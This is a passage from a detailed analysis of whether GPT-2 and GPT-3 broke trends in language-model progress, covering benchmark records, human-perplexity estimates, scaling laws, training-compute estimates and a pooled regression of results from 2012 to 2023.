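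Google Research's announcement of Transformer-XL reports improvements from 1.06 to 0.99 on enwik8 and from 1.13 to 1.08 on text8. GPT-2 then reached 0.93 on enwik8 and 0.98 on text8. Its improvement was slightly smaller than Transformer-XL's on enwik8 and twice as large on text8.

Rami Al-Rfou and colleagues had set the earlier pair of records in August 2018, five months before Transformer-XL. The improvement between the two implies a rate of 0.168 bits a year on enwik8 and 0.12 on text8, which puts GPT-2 about three months ahead of the trend on enwik8 and nine months ahead on text8. Five months is a very short baseline, and it covers a burst of progress from transformers. If the longer-run rate was half as fast, the leads would be about eight and nineteen months.

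The gains look tiny partly because they are measured per character. A word is about six characters, counting the space, so the gain of 0.10 bits per character on text8 is roughly 0.42 nats per word, more than GPT-2's gain on Penn Treebank. It is a shorter lead in time than on Penn Treebank because character-level scores had been improving so quickly.

| Parameters | enwik8 (bits per byte) | text8 (bits per character) | Children's Book Test, common nouns | Children's Book Test, named entities |
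|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record before GPT-2 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 85.7% | 82.3% |
| 117 million | 1.16 | 1.17 | 87.65% | 83.4% |
| 345 million | 1.01 | 1.06 | 92.35% | 87.1% |
| 762 million | 0.97 | 1.02 | 93.45% | 88.0% |
| 1,542 million | 0.93 | 0.98 | 93.30% | 89.05% |

Transformer-XL used 277 million parameters on these tests. OpenAI's 345-million-parameter model was 0.02 bits worse on enwik8 and 0.02 bits better on text8, so the two approaches performed about equally at a similar size. Most of GPT-2's margin came from its larger size. As on WikiText-103, GPT-2 achieved its results without training on Wikipedia pages. Overlap between training and test text doesn't undermine the enwik8 result, since WebText contained 6.31% of the test's eight-word sequences and the benchmark's own training text contained 7.50%. On text8, WebText had slightly more overlap than the benchmark's training text, 3.94%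 against 2.34%.

GPT-2's lead on enwik8 almost disappeared within two months. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applied dynamic evaluation to Transformer-XL and reached 0.940 on enwik8 and 1.038 on text8 with less than a fifth of GPT-2's parameters. In the same month, *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019) matched Transformer-XL's 0.99 on enwik8 with fewer than half the parameters and a window of 12,288 bytes. The Sparse Transformer's enwik8 score improved with more context, the opposite of what happens on One Billion Word.

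Some accounts of these records omit GPT-2. The dynamic-evaluation paper claimed the state of the art on both tests, although GPT-2 had better scores on both. In November 2019, *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* claimed a new state of the art of 0.97 on enwik8, which was worse than both GPT-2's score and the dynamic-evaluation result. A trend line built from such claims would show no jump in February 2019.

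### The Children's Book Test

Hill and colleagues created the Children's Book Test in 2015. A model is given a passage from a children's book with one word missing and picks the answer from ten choices. GPT-2 calculates how probable the rest of the sentence is with each choice filled in. It raised the record for common nouns from 85.7% to 93.3%, removing about half of the remaining errors, and the record for named entities, such as characters, from 82.3% to 89.05%, removing about two-fifths. Radford and colleagues report scores on the validation set because one of the books in the test set, *The Jungle Book*, was in WebText.

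The earlier record holders had also trained on outside text, a large collection of out-of-copyright books. But their result dated from 2016, and even OpenAI's smallest model beat it. As with LAMBADA's old perplexity record, some of the gain probably comes from progress since then that nobody had measured on this test.

### A human score from a different dataset

The claim that humans have a perplexity of about 12, compared with GPT-3's 20.5, combines results from two different benchmarks. GPT-3's score is from Penn Treebank, while the human figure comes from an experiment with One Billion Word in which nobody was asked to predict a word. Taken at face value, the comparison would put GPT-3 well short of human performance. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a talk by Steve Omohundro as a commonly cited source for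 the claim. Omohundro gave the talk, which was about GPT-3, to the research company Numenta on July 1, 2020, and later posted it online as *Numenta Research Meeting* (Omohundro, 2020).

Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) ran that experiment in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*. They trained 24 language models and had each one complete 400 news sentences from the first eight words, always choosing the most probable next word. They mixed the results with the original sentences, and 288 people rated how human each sentence seemed. A model's score was the number of its sentences rated "clearly human" divided by the number rated "clearly unhuman". The best model had a perplexity of 33.6 and scored 3.51, while the original sentences scored 7.95. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the models' scores and extended it to 7.95, which it reached at a perplexity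 of 12.

Shen and colleagues had to extrapolate the curve a full nat beyond the best model, and the data near that end were noisy. One model with a perplexity of 35.9 had a human-judgement score of 1.54, while a worse one at 39.8 scored 2.91. They called the study preliminary, but found support in Claude Shannon's guessing experiments, whose lower estimate of 0.648 bits per character gives a perplexity of 11.8 for words of 5.5 characters. In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the forum post behind the 2022 paper, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence put the upper end of Shannon's estimates at 1.3 bits, which gives a perplexity of 142 for words of the same length.

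Shlegeris and colleagues also asked 60 people to guess the next token in web pages. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Having to guess fragments of words may have put people at a disadvantage, and the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. A second experiment estimated human perplexity by asking people which of two tokens was more likely, and people did worse than the smallest GPT-2 model. Poorly calibrated answers probably inflated that estimate, so it can't reliably replace the figure of 12. It still suggests that GPT-3 predicts tokens better than people do, the reverse of the order on Omohundro's slide.

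Shlegeris and colleagues think the extrapolation invalidates the comparison. They consider the mismatch of datasets a small problem, because GPT-2 did only slightly worse on One Billion Word than on Penn Treebank. The mismatch is a more serious problem for measuring trends. GPT-2's two scores differ by 0.16 nats, which is more than a year of progress on Penn Treebank. The record perplexities in early 2019 were 21.8 on One Billion Word and 46.54 on Penn Treebank, a difference of 0.76 nats in the other direction. The difference depends on what each model was trained on, so no fixed correction can convert scores on one dataset into scores on the other.

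Scores on the same dataset are not always comparable. Shen and colleagues used a vocabulary one-fifth the usual size, dropped sentences with colons or quotation marks, and scored only the words after the first eight, so their score of 12 should not be plotted on the same line as Transformer-XL's 21.8. Plotting Penn Treebank and One Billion Word scores on one line would be even more misleading. GPT-2's 35.76 on Penn Treebank would look worse than the 23.7 that Jozefowicz and colleagues had reached on One Billion Word three years earlier. GPT-3's 20.5, which beat the best pre-GPT-2 score on Penn Treebank by 0.82 nats, would appear to improve on the record by only 0.06.

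## Loss plotted against training compute: a smooth curve and a sudden increase in spending

GPT-3's loss lies close to a curve that relates loss to training compute, so it did not break the trend by that measure. But the curve covers only OpenAI's transformers and does not explain why compute rose so quickly. GPT-3 used almost 600 times as much compute as BERT-Large had used 19 months earlier. Most of that rise had already happened in Google's models by January 2020. GPT-3 was between about two months and a year ahead of the trend in compute when measured from the largest models of late 2019 and early 2020, and about five years ahead when measured from the slower growth of language models before BERT.

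### The scaling law

Four months before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a transformer's loss depends on its size, its training text and the compute spent on it. The group, at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, an enlarged WebText with 96 GB of text, and tested them on pages held back from the same collection. They estimated compute with a simple rule:

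compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training compute is usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A given amount of compute can train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on less. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the size that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best losses followed a power law, with compute in petaflop/s-days:

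loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / compute)^0.050

This formula corrects for the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its weights. Without the correction the exponent is 0.057, but Kaplan and colleagues recommend the corrected version for predictions. The constant 3.1 × 10⁸ changes with the tokenizer, so it has no deeper meaning.

The relationship between loss and compute held as compute grew by eight orders of magnitude. Other design choices made little difference as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solid theory of why the relationship holds, which makes it hard to know when to trust it.

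### GPT-3 as a test of the law

Brown and colleagues trained models of eight sizes partly to test this law. Their chart of loss against compute also includes six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. It extends the earlier trend by two orders of magnitude, and they report only small deviations from this curve:

loss = 2.57 × compute^−0.048

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the curve gives:

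2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 = 1.73 nats per token

The formula from January 2020 gives 1.76 for the same compute. The agreement is partly luck, since the two groups of models used different validation text and GPT-3 had a context window twice as long. Still, anyone who knew in advance how much compute GPT-3 would use could have predicted its loss quite well.

The formula also shows what a tenfold increase in compute buys:

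| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss on the curve (nats per token) | Perplexity per token | Gain from the last tenfold increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.64 | 2.42 | 11.2 | |
| 36.4 | 2.16 | 8.7 | 0.25 |
| 364 | 1.94 | 6.9 | 0.23 |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 5.7 | 0.20 |
| 36,400 | 1.55 | 4.7 | 0.18 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 10.5%, so the gain in nats shrinks as the loss falls. Halving the loss would take about 1.9 million times as much compute. The perplexities in the table are per token and on text like GPT-3's training data, so they are not comparable with GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 per word on Penn Treebank.

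The curve is so shallow that doubling compute lowers the loss by only 3.3%, so a small deviation in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. If GPT-3's loss were 3% above the curve, a model on the curve could have matched it with little more than half the compute. Similarly, a new method that made training twice as efficient would lower the loss by about 3%, which is easy to miss on a chart that covers many orders of magnitude.

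The evidence is also sparsest at the highest levels of compute. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, used 268 petaflop/s-days, so only one training run covers the last thirteenfold increase in compute. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) follows a stricter rule when it estimates the best model size for each level of compute. It drops a level from the fit if the best size is usually at the edge of the range tested, because a model outside that range might have done better. GPT-3 was at the edge of its range, since OpenAI trained no larger model to compare it with.

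The final losses of the smaller GPT-3 models are not the lowest possible for the compute they used either. All eight models processed 300 billion tokens, which *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* describes as more data than is compute-efficient. The chart therefore plots each model's loss throughout training, so a small model can lie on the curve partway through training and above it later.

### Where the law should stop working

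Kaplan and colleagues expected the law to fail eventually, and GPT-3 came close to the point where they expected the failure. Their recipe puts most additional compute into larger models, so a tenfold increase in compute calls for only about twice as much training text. The amount of text limits how low the loss can go. They estimated that this limit falls with compute to the power of −0.03, while the main formula has the loss falling with compute to the power of −0.05. The formula must therefore eventually give a loss lower than the text allows.

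"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" placed the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token, and warned that these values could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute. A slight departure from the curve at GPT-3's scale would therefore be consistent with the warning, though one model isn't enough to tell whether the curve is starting to bend or the training run was imperfect.

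*Scaling Language Models* (2021) plots loss against model size for DeepMind's models. On logarithmic scales, the points from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters form an approximately straight line, but Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, departs noticeably from it. The paper offers two possible explanations, that Gopher needed more training or that the power law itself changes at this scale. The law seemed to hold on PG-19, a collection of books, but was far off on Curation Corpus, a set of summaries. GPT-3's smooth result on one validation set therefore doesn't guarantee smooth results on every benchmark.

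### One family of models on one validation set

The GPT-3 curve compares models with nearly the same design, trained by one company on the same mixture of text. It shows that the largest model follows the same trend as the smaller ones. It cannot show whether these models continued the trend of the LSTMs that held the Penn Treebank record, because the chart includes none of those LSTMs.

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same data as their transformers. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage equally well but fell behind on later tokens, where a model has more preceding text to use. Switching from LSTMs to transformers therefore moved models onto a different curve, and GPT-3's smooth progress along the transformer curve doesn't show how large that change was.

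The choice of training text can also matter as much as a large increase in compute. Jurassic-1, a model from AI21 Labs, has 178 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it used almost exactly as much compute as GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* lists both models' scores on parts of the Pile, a public collection of texts from many sources:

| Test text | GPT-3 (bits per byte) | Jurassic-1 (bits per byte) | Difference in loss |
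|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.37 | 1.04 | −24% |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.975 | 0.869 | −11% |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 0.946 | 0.857 | −9% |
| Film subtitles | 0.932 | 0.879 | −6% |
| Books | 0.802 | 0.835 | +4% |

On Hacker News, two models with equal compute differ in loss by about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would produce. On the mathematics problems, the difference is more than twice as large. These comparisons assume that loss on each text follows roughly the same power law as loss on GPT-3's validation set. Kaplan and colleagues found nearly identical exponents for model size on several kinds of text, which gives this assumption some support. Separating the effect of compute from the effects of data and methods across the whole field requires models from many laboratories, as in the regressions on results from 2012 to 2023.

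### How much compute each model used

Whether training compute jumped depends on how much the earlier models used. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains a database of more than 3,200 AI systems. Developers often do not report compute directly, so some of the database's figures are estimates with a confidence rating, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains.

The table combines published figures with new estimates from the six-operations rule:

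| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Source and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Below 2.3 × 10²⁰ | Upper limit from the smallest GPT-3 model |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | About 1.2 × 10²¹ | Assumes 131 billion training tokens; could be off by several times |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 8.3 billion parameters and 157 billion tokens |
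| T5-11B | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | Brown and colleagues |
| Meena | January 2020 | Roughly 10²³ | Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | 1.6 × 10²² | 17 billion parameters and 157 billion tokens |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Brown and colleagues |

Google's T5-11B and its chatbot Meena are easy to overlook because neither holds a perplexity record on the benchmarks GPT-2 and GPT-3 were tested on. T5-11B has 11 billion parameters, but it processes its input with one half of its network and generates its output with the other. Each token passes through only half of the parameters, so Brown and colleagues count three operations per parameter instead of six.

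Even the published figures are uncertain. For RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model from July 2019, Brown and colleagues give 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, while Epoch AI's *Training cluster size* gives 8.5 × 10²¹, about twice as much. The two sources agree on GPT-3. A factor of two matters little in what follows, because training compute was doubling in less than a year at the time.

GPT-1's compute figure is only an upper limit. The smallest GPT-3 model is slightly larger than GPT-1 and used 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP to process 300 billion tokens. GPT-1 had less than a tenth of GPT-2's training text, or under a billion tokens, so it would have needed more than 300 passes through that text to use as much compute.

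The compute estimate for GPT-2 is the least certain because the number of passes OpenAI made over the training data, WebText, is not public. The estimate assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 for as long as Kaplan and colleagues usually trained their models, which would be about 14 passes. WebText contains about 9.5 billion tokens, judging by the ratio of tokens to text in WebText2, so a single pass would have taken only 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

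On the 14-pass estimate, GPT-2 used just over twice as much compute as BERT-Large had four months earlier. This was not a sudden increase, and it is consistent with GPT-2's narrow margin over the record on WikiText-103. GPT-3 used about 260 times as much compute as GPT-2. Loss on the curve falls by 0.53 nats per token between those two compute levels, or about 0.6 nats per word if Penn Treebank has 10 to 20% more tokens than words. GPT-3's actual gain over GPT-2 on Penn Treebank was 0.56 nats per word. This close match depends on the uncertain estimate of GPT-2's compute, and the curve describes a different kind of text. But the match agrees with the evidence from model size that the Penn Treebank jump did not require an unusual improvement in method.

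### How far GPT-3 was ahead in compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known estimate of growth in training compute, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (3.5 months as first published), a total increase of more than 300,000 times. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* notes that OpenAI selected well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. A broader set of systems that runs to 2022 gives a longer doubling time of 5.7 months, although that period includes GPT-3.

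The lead in years follows from the same reasoning as the discontinuity formula:

years ahead = (number of doublings × months per doubling − months elapsed) / 12

T5-11B came seven months before GPT-3, which used 9.5 times as much compute, or 3.25 doublings. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, GPT-3 was (3.25 × 5.7 − 7) / 12, or about 1.0 year, ahead. The result varies with the starting model and the growth rate:

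| Starting model | Increase to GPT-3 | Lead at 3.4 months per doubling (years) | Lead at 5.7 months per doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 589 times | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| T5-11B | 9.5 times | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Meena | About 3 times | 0.1 | 0.5 |

T5-11B and Meena are better starting points for judging GPT-3 alone, because each used more compute than any earlier language model in the table. Measured from either one, GPT-3 was at most about a year ahead of the trend, which is at the low end of Barnett's estimate of one or two years for GPT-3's Penn Treebank score.

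GPT-3 was behind OpenAI's trend for AI as a whole, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. Epoch AI reports that two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and that no other model approached that scale until Meena. At that rate of doubling, the largest training run should have reached GPT-3's compute in 2018, about two years before it did.

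That comparison reveals more about the trend than about GPT-3, because almost any model looks ordinary next to a trend too steep to sustain. The year OpenAI published its estimate, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing so fast would quickly become unaffordable. A later report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *AI and Compute*, projected that the trend would reach a breaking point in December 2025, when it would exceed the supply of specialized chips in the cloud. A supply ten times as large would delay that date by only a year.

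Before 2018, training compute for language models followed its own, slower trend. Epoch AI's list of large computing clusters includes a language model from 2007 that used 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and another from January 2013 that used 2.6 × 10¹⁸. BERT-Large used 205 times as much as the 2013 model, a doubling every nine months. Against that trend, T5-11B was 3.5 years ahead, Meena 4.4 and GPT-3 5.3. The baseline is weak because it has just two endpoints, and because a list that ranks systems by number of chips may leave out language models that used more compute on fewer chips. Still, the faster growth after BERT-Large is clear enough. Google multiplied its compute for language models by 62 in the year from BERT-Large to T5-11B, and GPT-3 would have used slightly more compute than it did if that pace had continued from T5-11B.

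GPT-3 therefore came near the end of a rapid increase that involved several companies. OpenAI's contribution was still large. Epoch AI lists 10,000 chips for GPT-3, compared with 1,024 for RoBERTa-Large and 1,536 for OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2.

### Whether a jump in investment counts

Readers of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued over how to classify this. The post reviewed 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, judged that 12 had shown a big discontinuity, and in passing described GPT-3 as "maybe a discontinuity for language models".

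One commenter objected that GPT-3 was almost a central example of continuous progress. OpenAI had noticed a scaling law, tested whether it would continue to hold, and found that it did. Another commenter replied that the law and the researchers' expectations were irrelevant, and that the judgment should depend on how far GPT-3 had lowered the best perplexity on large collections of internet text and how long it took to train. No suitable record of the best perplexity on such text exists, because laboratories report loss on their own validation sets, so the older benchmarks are the closest substitute.

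The first commenter then distinguished technology from investment. If a developer gets better results by spending more along a known curve, any discontinuity is in the spending. Spending has causes that researchers can study directly, such as budgets and the supply of chips, so a jump in spending would be easier to foresee than an unexpected improvement in method. The commenter also doubted that GPT-3 was a jump in investment, and thought any such jump in language models had probably come earlier, in 2018 or 2019. The compute estimates support that timing, since T5-11B accounts for most of the lead over the older trend.

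Another participant pointed out that several of the historical discontinuities identified by AI Impacts had also come from sudden investment. AI Impacts considers only whether performance arrived earlier than expected from the prior trend, so it would be inconsistent to exclude GPT-3 because its performance came from OpenAI's spending.

The scaling law also doesn't shrink a lead measured in years. Its small exponent limits the gain in nats from extra compute, but it limits each earlier year's gain in the same proportion. Progress was abrupt for someone who knew only the dates and scores of earlier language models, but knowing how much OpenAI would spend would have made it smooth.

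The post's author maintained that OpenAI had spent more and built a much larger model sooner than expected. Another commenter noted that GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG, which was only about four months older, and that this might break even an exponential trend. GPT-3 did break the exponential trend, but not by much. Model size had grown 50-fold in the 16 months from BERT-Large to Turing-NLG, and at that rate a model the size of GPT-3 would have appeared about half a year later than it did.

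None of these leads reaches ten years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that jumps larger than that are rare in any technology. Compute is already growing so fast that investment alone could hardly produce one. The commenter who favoured continuity imagined a secret five-year American project costing about a trillion dollars, 10,000 times the assumed cost of the largest projects of the time. If compute doubled every 3.4 months, as OpenAI found, the project would be slightly less than four years ahead. If it doubled every nine months, as it had for language models before BERT, the project would be about ten years ahead, which is the threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

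## Pooled results from 2012 to 2023: how much of the gain compute and better methods explain

Results from 231 language models suggest that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They also suggest that larger models and training sets lowered loss more than better methods did, which would make scale the main reason GPT-2 and GPT-3 improved on earlier models. But the analysis assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, and its typical error is almost as large as GPT-2's whole gain on Penn Treebank, so it cannot show whether either model broke the trend. Later experiments suggest that methods improved unevenly, that most of the gain came from the switch to transformers, and that the gain grew as developers used more compute.

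### How the analysis works

OpenAI's scaling law describes one company's models. To cover the whole field, Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, gathered perplexities on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Of more than 400 models, 231 had a known publication date, parameter count and training-set size. The researchers used at most three models from any one paper. They left out models that use a cache, look up passages in a database or come from an automated search over designs, because they expected such models to scale differently. This rule excludes Grave and colleagues' cache model, an early record holder on WikiText-103.

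The analysis starts from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from results. The N term shrinks as models grow, and the D term shrinks as training sets grow. Ho and colleagues usually set E to zero because they can't estimate it well from their data.

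To measure improvements in method, they replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow every year:

effective parameters = N × exp(a × years since a reference date)

effective data = D × exp(b × years since a reference date)

If b were 0.69, effective data would double every year. A model trained on one billion tokens would then score as well as a model of the same effective size trained on two billion tokens a year earlier. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b.

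In the preferred version of the fit, effective data doubles about every 6.6 months and effective parameters hardly change, but this split is unreliable. When Ho and colleagues refit random resamples of their data, a higher value of a usually came with a lower value of b, so the fit estimates the combined rate much better than either part. The formula also cannot distinguish better methods from better text, so if OpenAI's filtering made WebText more useful per token, the fit would count that as an improvement in method.

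Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula, which differ in details such as whether each benchmark has its own constants. They judged each version by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing score. The version they chose accounts for about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores (R² ≈ 0.91).

### How fast methods improved

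With the preferred version, the compute needed for a fixed score halves every 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Combining the versions gives 7.5 months, which the published summary rounds to about eight, with an interval of 2 to 22 months. An earlier draft had a preferred estimate of 8.4 months and a much narrower interval. Ho and colleagues then corrected errors in the data and changed how they combined the versions to better reflect the differences among their estimates.

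The estimated gain from better methods varies greatly across the interval. At 7.5 months per halving, better methods had the same effect as about 22,000 times as much compute between 2014 and 2023. At 22 months the factor was about 30, and at two months it would exceed 10¹⁶, which is not believable. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the shortest halving times, and that they never directly observe a gain of even 10,000 times in their dataset.

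Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Combined with the 22,000-fold gain from better methods, this gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for about 58% of that increase.

Effective compute also gives another way to measure GPT-3's lead. If physical compute doubles every 5.7 months and methods halve the compute requirement every eight months, effective compute doubles every 3.3 months:

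months per doubling = 1 / (1/5.7 + 1/8) = 3.3

Measured from Google's T5-11B, GPT-3 had about two more doublings of physical compute than the trend predicted for its date. Counting physical compute alone, that surplus put it 1.0 year ahead of the trend. If GPT-3's methods were average for 2020, counting better methods as well reduces the lead to about 0.6 years (2.0 doublings × 3.3 months per doubling). Measured from BERT-Large, the lead falls from 2.8 years to 1.6. The same surplus represents less time when methods are counted because the field was gaining from them as well as from more compute.

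### What the fit attributes to scale in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Ho and colleagues also divided the predicted improvement between pairs of models among its causes. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. The transformer in the table is Baevski and Auli's 2018 model.

| Comparison | More parameters | More training data | Better methods |
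|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-2 | 48% | 20% | 33% |
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| 2016 LSTM to GPT-2 | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 2016 LSTM to GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Scale accounts for at least two-thirds of every improvement in the table and more than 90% of the improvement over the 2018 transformer. Across all the pairs they considered, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to compute and 5 to 40% to better methods.

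The 5% for GPT-2, however, is weak evidence about OpenAI's methods. The formula estimates the contribution of better methods only from a model's date, and GPT-2 appeared five months after Baevski and Auli's paper, so the fit could assign it only five months of average progress, whatever OpenAI had discovered. Ho and colleagues call the shares illustrative, and correcting their data moved eight percentage points of GPT-2's improvement over the 2018 transformer from training data to parameters. The table also dates GPT-3 to 2021 instead of 2020.

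The table does not compare GPT-2 with GPT-3 directly, but the headline rate of one halving every eight months allows a rough estimate. At that rate, better methods would contribute a factor of 3.7 over the 15 months between the two models, while physical compute rose by a factor of about 260. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would account for 19% of the increase in effective compute, with 8% and 48% at the ends of the published interval. The true share is probably towards the low end, because OpenAI kept almost the same design.

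These shares divide up the improvement that the formula predicts. To tell whether GPT-2 or GPT-3 beat the trend, we would need the differences between their actual and predicted losses (the residuals), which Ho and colleagues do not publish for individual models. Their charts show GPT-2's compute and the combinations of model size and data that should match its performance, but not whether it did better than a typical model of its size, data and date.

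### Why the fit could miss a jump

A formula that assumes methods improve by the same proportion every year will produce a smooth trend even if the real improvements came in bursts. Ho and colleagues also tried allowing the rate to change once, at the start of a chosen year from 2016 to 2020. Methods improved much faster after the start of 2017 than before it. The difference was usually slight for the other years, including 2019 and 2020, when GPT-2 and GPT-3 were released. They found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but warned that they had too little data to detect a modest one.

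This test would miss most of what was unusual about GPT-3. The formula already accounts for the model's size and training data, so even a hundredfold increase in compute would not change the rate of improvement from better methods. An improvement limited to one company's models would barely change that rate either, because it is an average over the whole field.

The fit's errors are also large. The average squared error on held-out models is about 0.048, so a typical error is √0.048, or about 0.22 nats. GPT-2 beat the earlier records by 0.26 nats on Penn Treebank and 0.05 on WikiText-103. Its size and data would explain part of those gains, and the rest would be hard to distinguish from noise. GPT-3 beat the same Penn Treebank record by much more, 0.82 nats, but the fit is least reliable at GPT-3's scale. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and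 GPT-3 used roughly 30 times the top of that range.

The high R² is also not evidence of steady progress in methods, because most of the formula's predictive power comes from model size and data. In the draft of their paper, Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula in which methods never improve. Its typical error was 0.25 nats, only slightly worse than the 0.22 nats of their preferred formula.

A formula that used total compute instead of parameters and data did far worse, with a typical error of 0.85 nats. It would treat a model with one parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens as equal to one with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens. That example is extreme, but the ratio of parameters to tokens varied by more than five orders of magnitude across the dataset. The smooth relationship between loss and compute among OpenAI's models therefore does not extend to the field as a whole.

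### Differences in training and testing

The 231 scores come from models that researchers trained and tested in different ways. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with several changes to see how much this matters:

| Version of the analysis | Months for required compute to halve | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| Only models trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 (90%) |
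| Adjusted for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 (90%) |
| With a minimum possible loss | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 (90%) |
| All models from each paper, treated as related | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 (90%) |
| Repeated passes over the training data counted in full | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0 (95%) |
| Repeated passes counted with diminishing returns | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9 (95%) |

The second row shows whether mixing zero-shot and ordinary results affects the estimate. About 85% of the models had trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text, and restricting the fit to them barely changed the estimate. Only about 2% had trained on neither, and the rest had trained on both. GPT-2 belongs with the 2%, because WebText excluded Wikipedia and OpenAI did no further training for the benchmarks. GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia, so it doesn't belong with the 85% on the WikiText benchmarks either.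 The check therefore supports the long-run rate but excludes the kind of result that matters most for judging whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 broke the trend.

The lack of Wikipedia pages in GPT-2's training data could move it a long way from the trend. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of the GPT-3 design. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to its training data, without increasing the total, lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, a gain of 0.39 nats. An average year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10%, or 0.105 nats, so the change in data was worth almost four years of such progress. Ho and colleagues say the missing pages probably make GPT-2's WikiText scores look worse than they should.

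Tokenization can push scores in the opposite direction. Ho and colleagues warn that the switch from whole words to fragments of words could exaggerate progress from GPT onwards. Adjusting for vocabulary size hardly changed their estimate, probably because most models tested on a given benchmark used similar vocabularies. GPT-2's published scores are per word, so they should not have this problem.

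Repeated passes over the training text are a larger source of uncertainty. The preferred fit counts each text once, however many times a model is trained on it. For GPT-2, this count may be less than a tenth of the text it processed. Some smaller models in the dataset were trained on the same text between 100 and 1,000 times. The number of passes is unknown for about 100 models, which the last two rows of the table leave out. When Ho and colleagues assumed a single pass for those models and counted all passes in full, the interval ran from −7.3 to 20.2 months, and they found no statistically significant improvement in methods. They prefer not to count passes in full because training on the same text again brings diminishing returns.

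The pooled analysis did not control for how much preceding text each model could use. By a rough calculation, longer contexts lowered loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as better methods did. Some of GPT-2's and GPT-3's advantage may therefore come from longer contexts. Differences in how the benchmark text is cleaned up, or in how far the test window moves at each step, can also each change perplexity by about 10%, equivalent to one year of progress.

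Ho and colleagues argue that such differences cannot explain the overall trend, because testing procedures would have had to become 10% more favourable every year. That is a good defence of an average over a decade and hundreds of models, but it doesn't apply to a single model, because one unusual choice can shift that model's score by the equivalent of a year or more of progress.

### Gains that grow with compute

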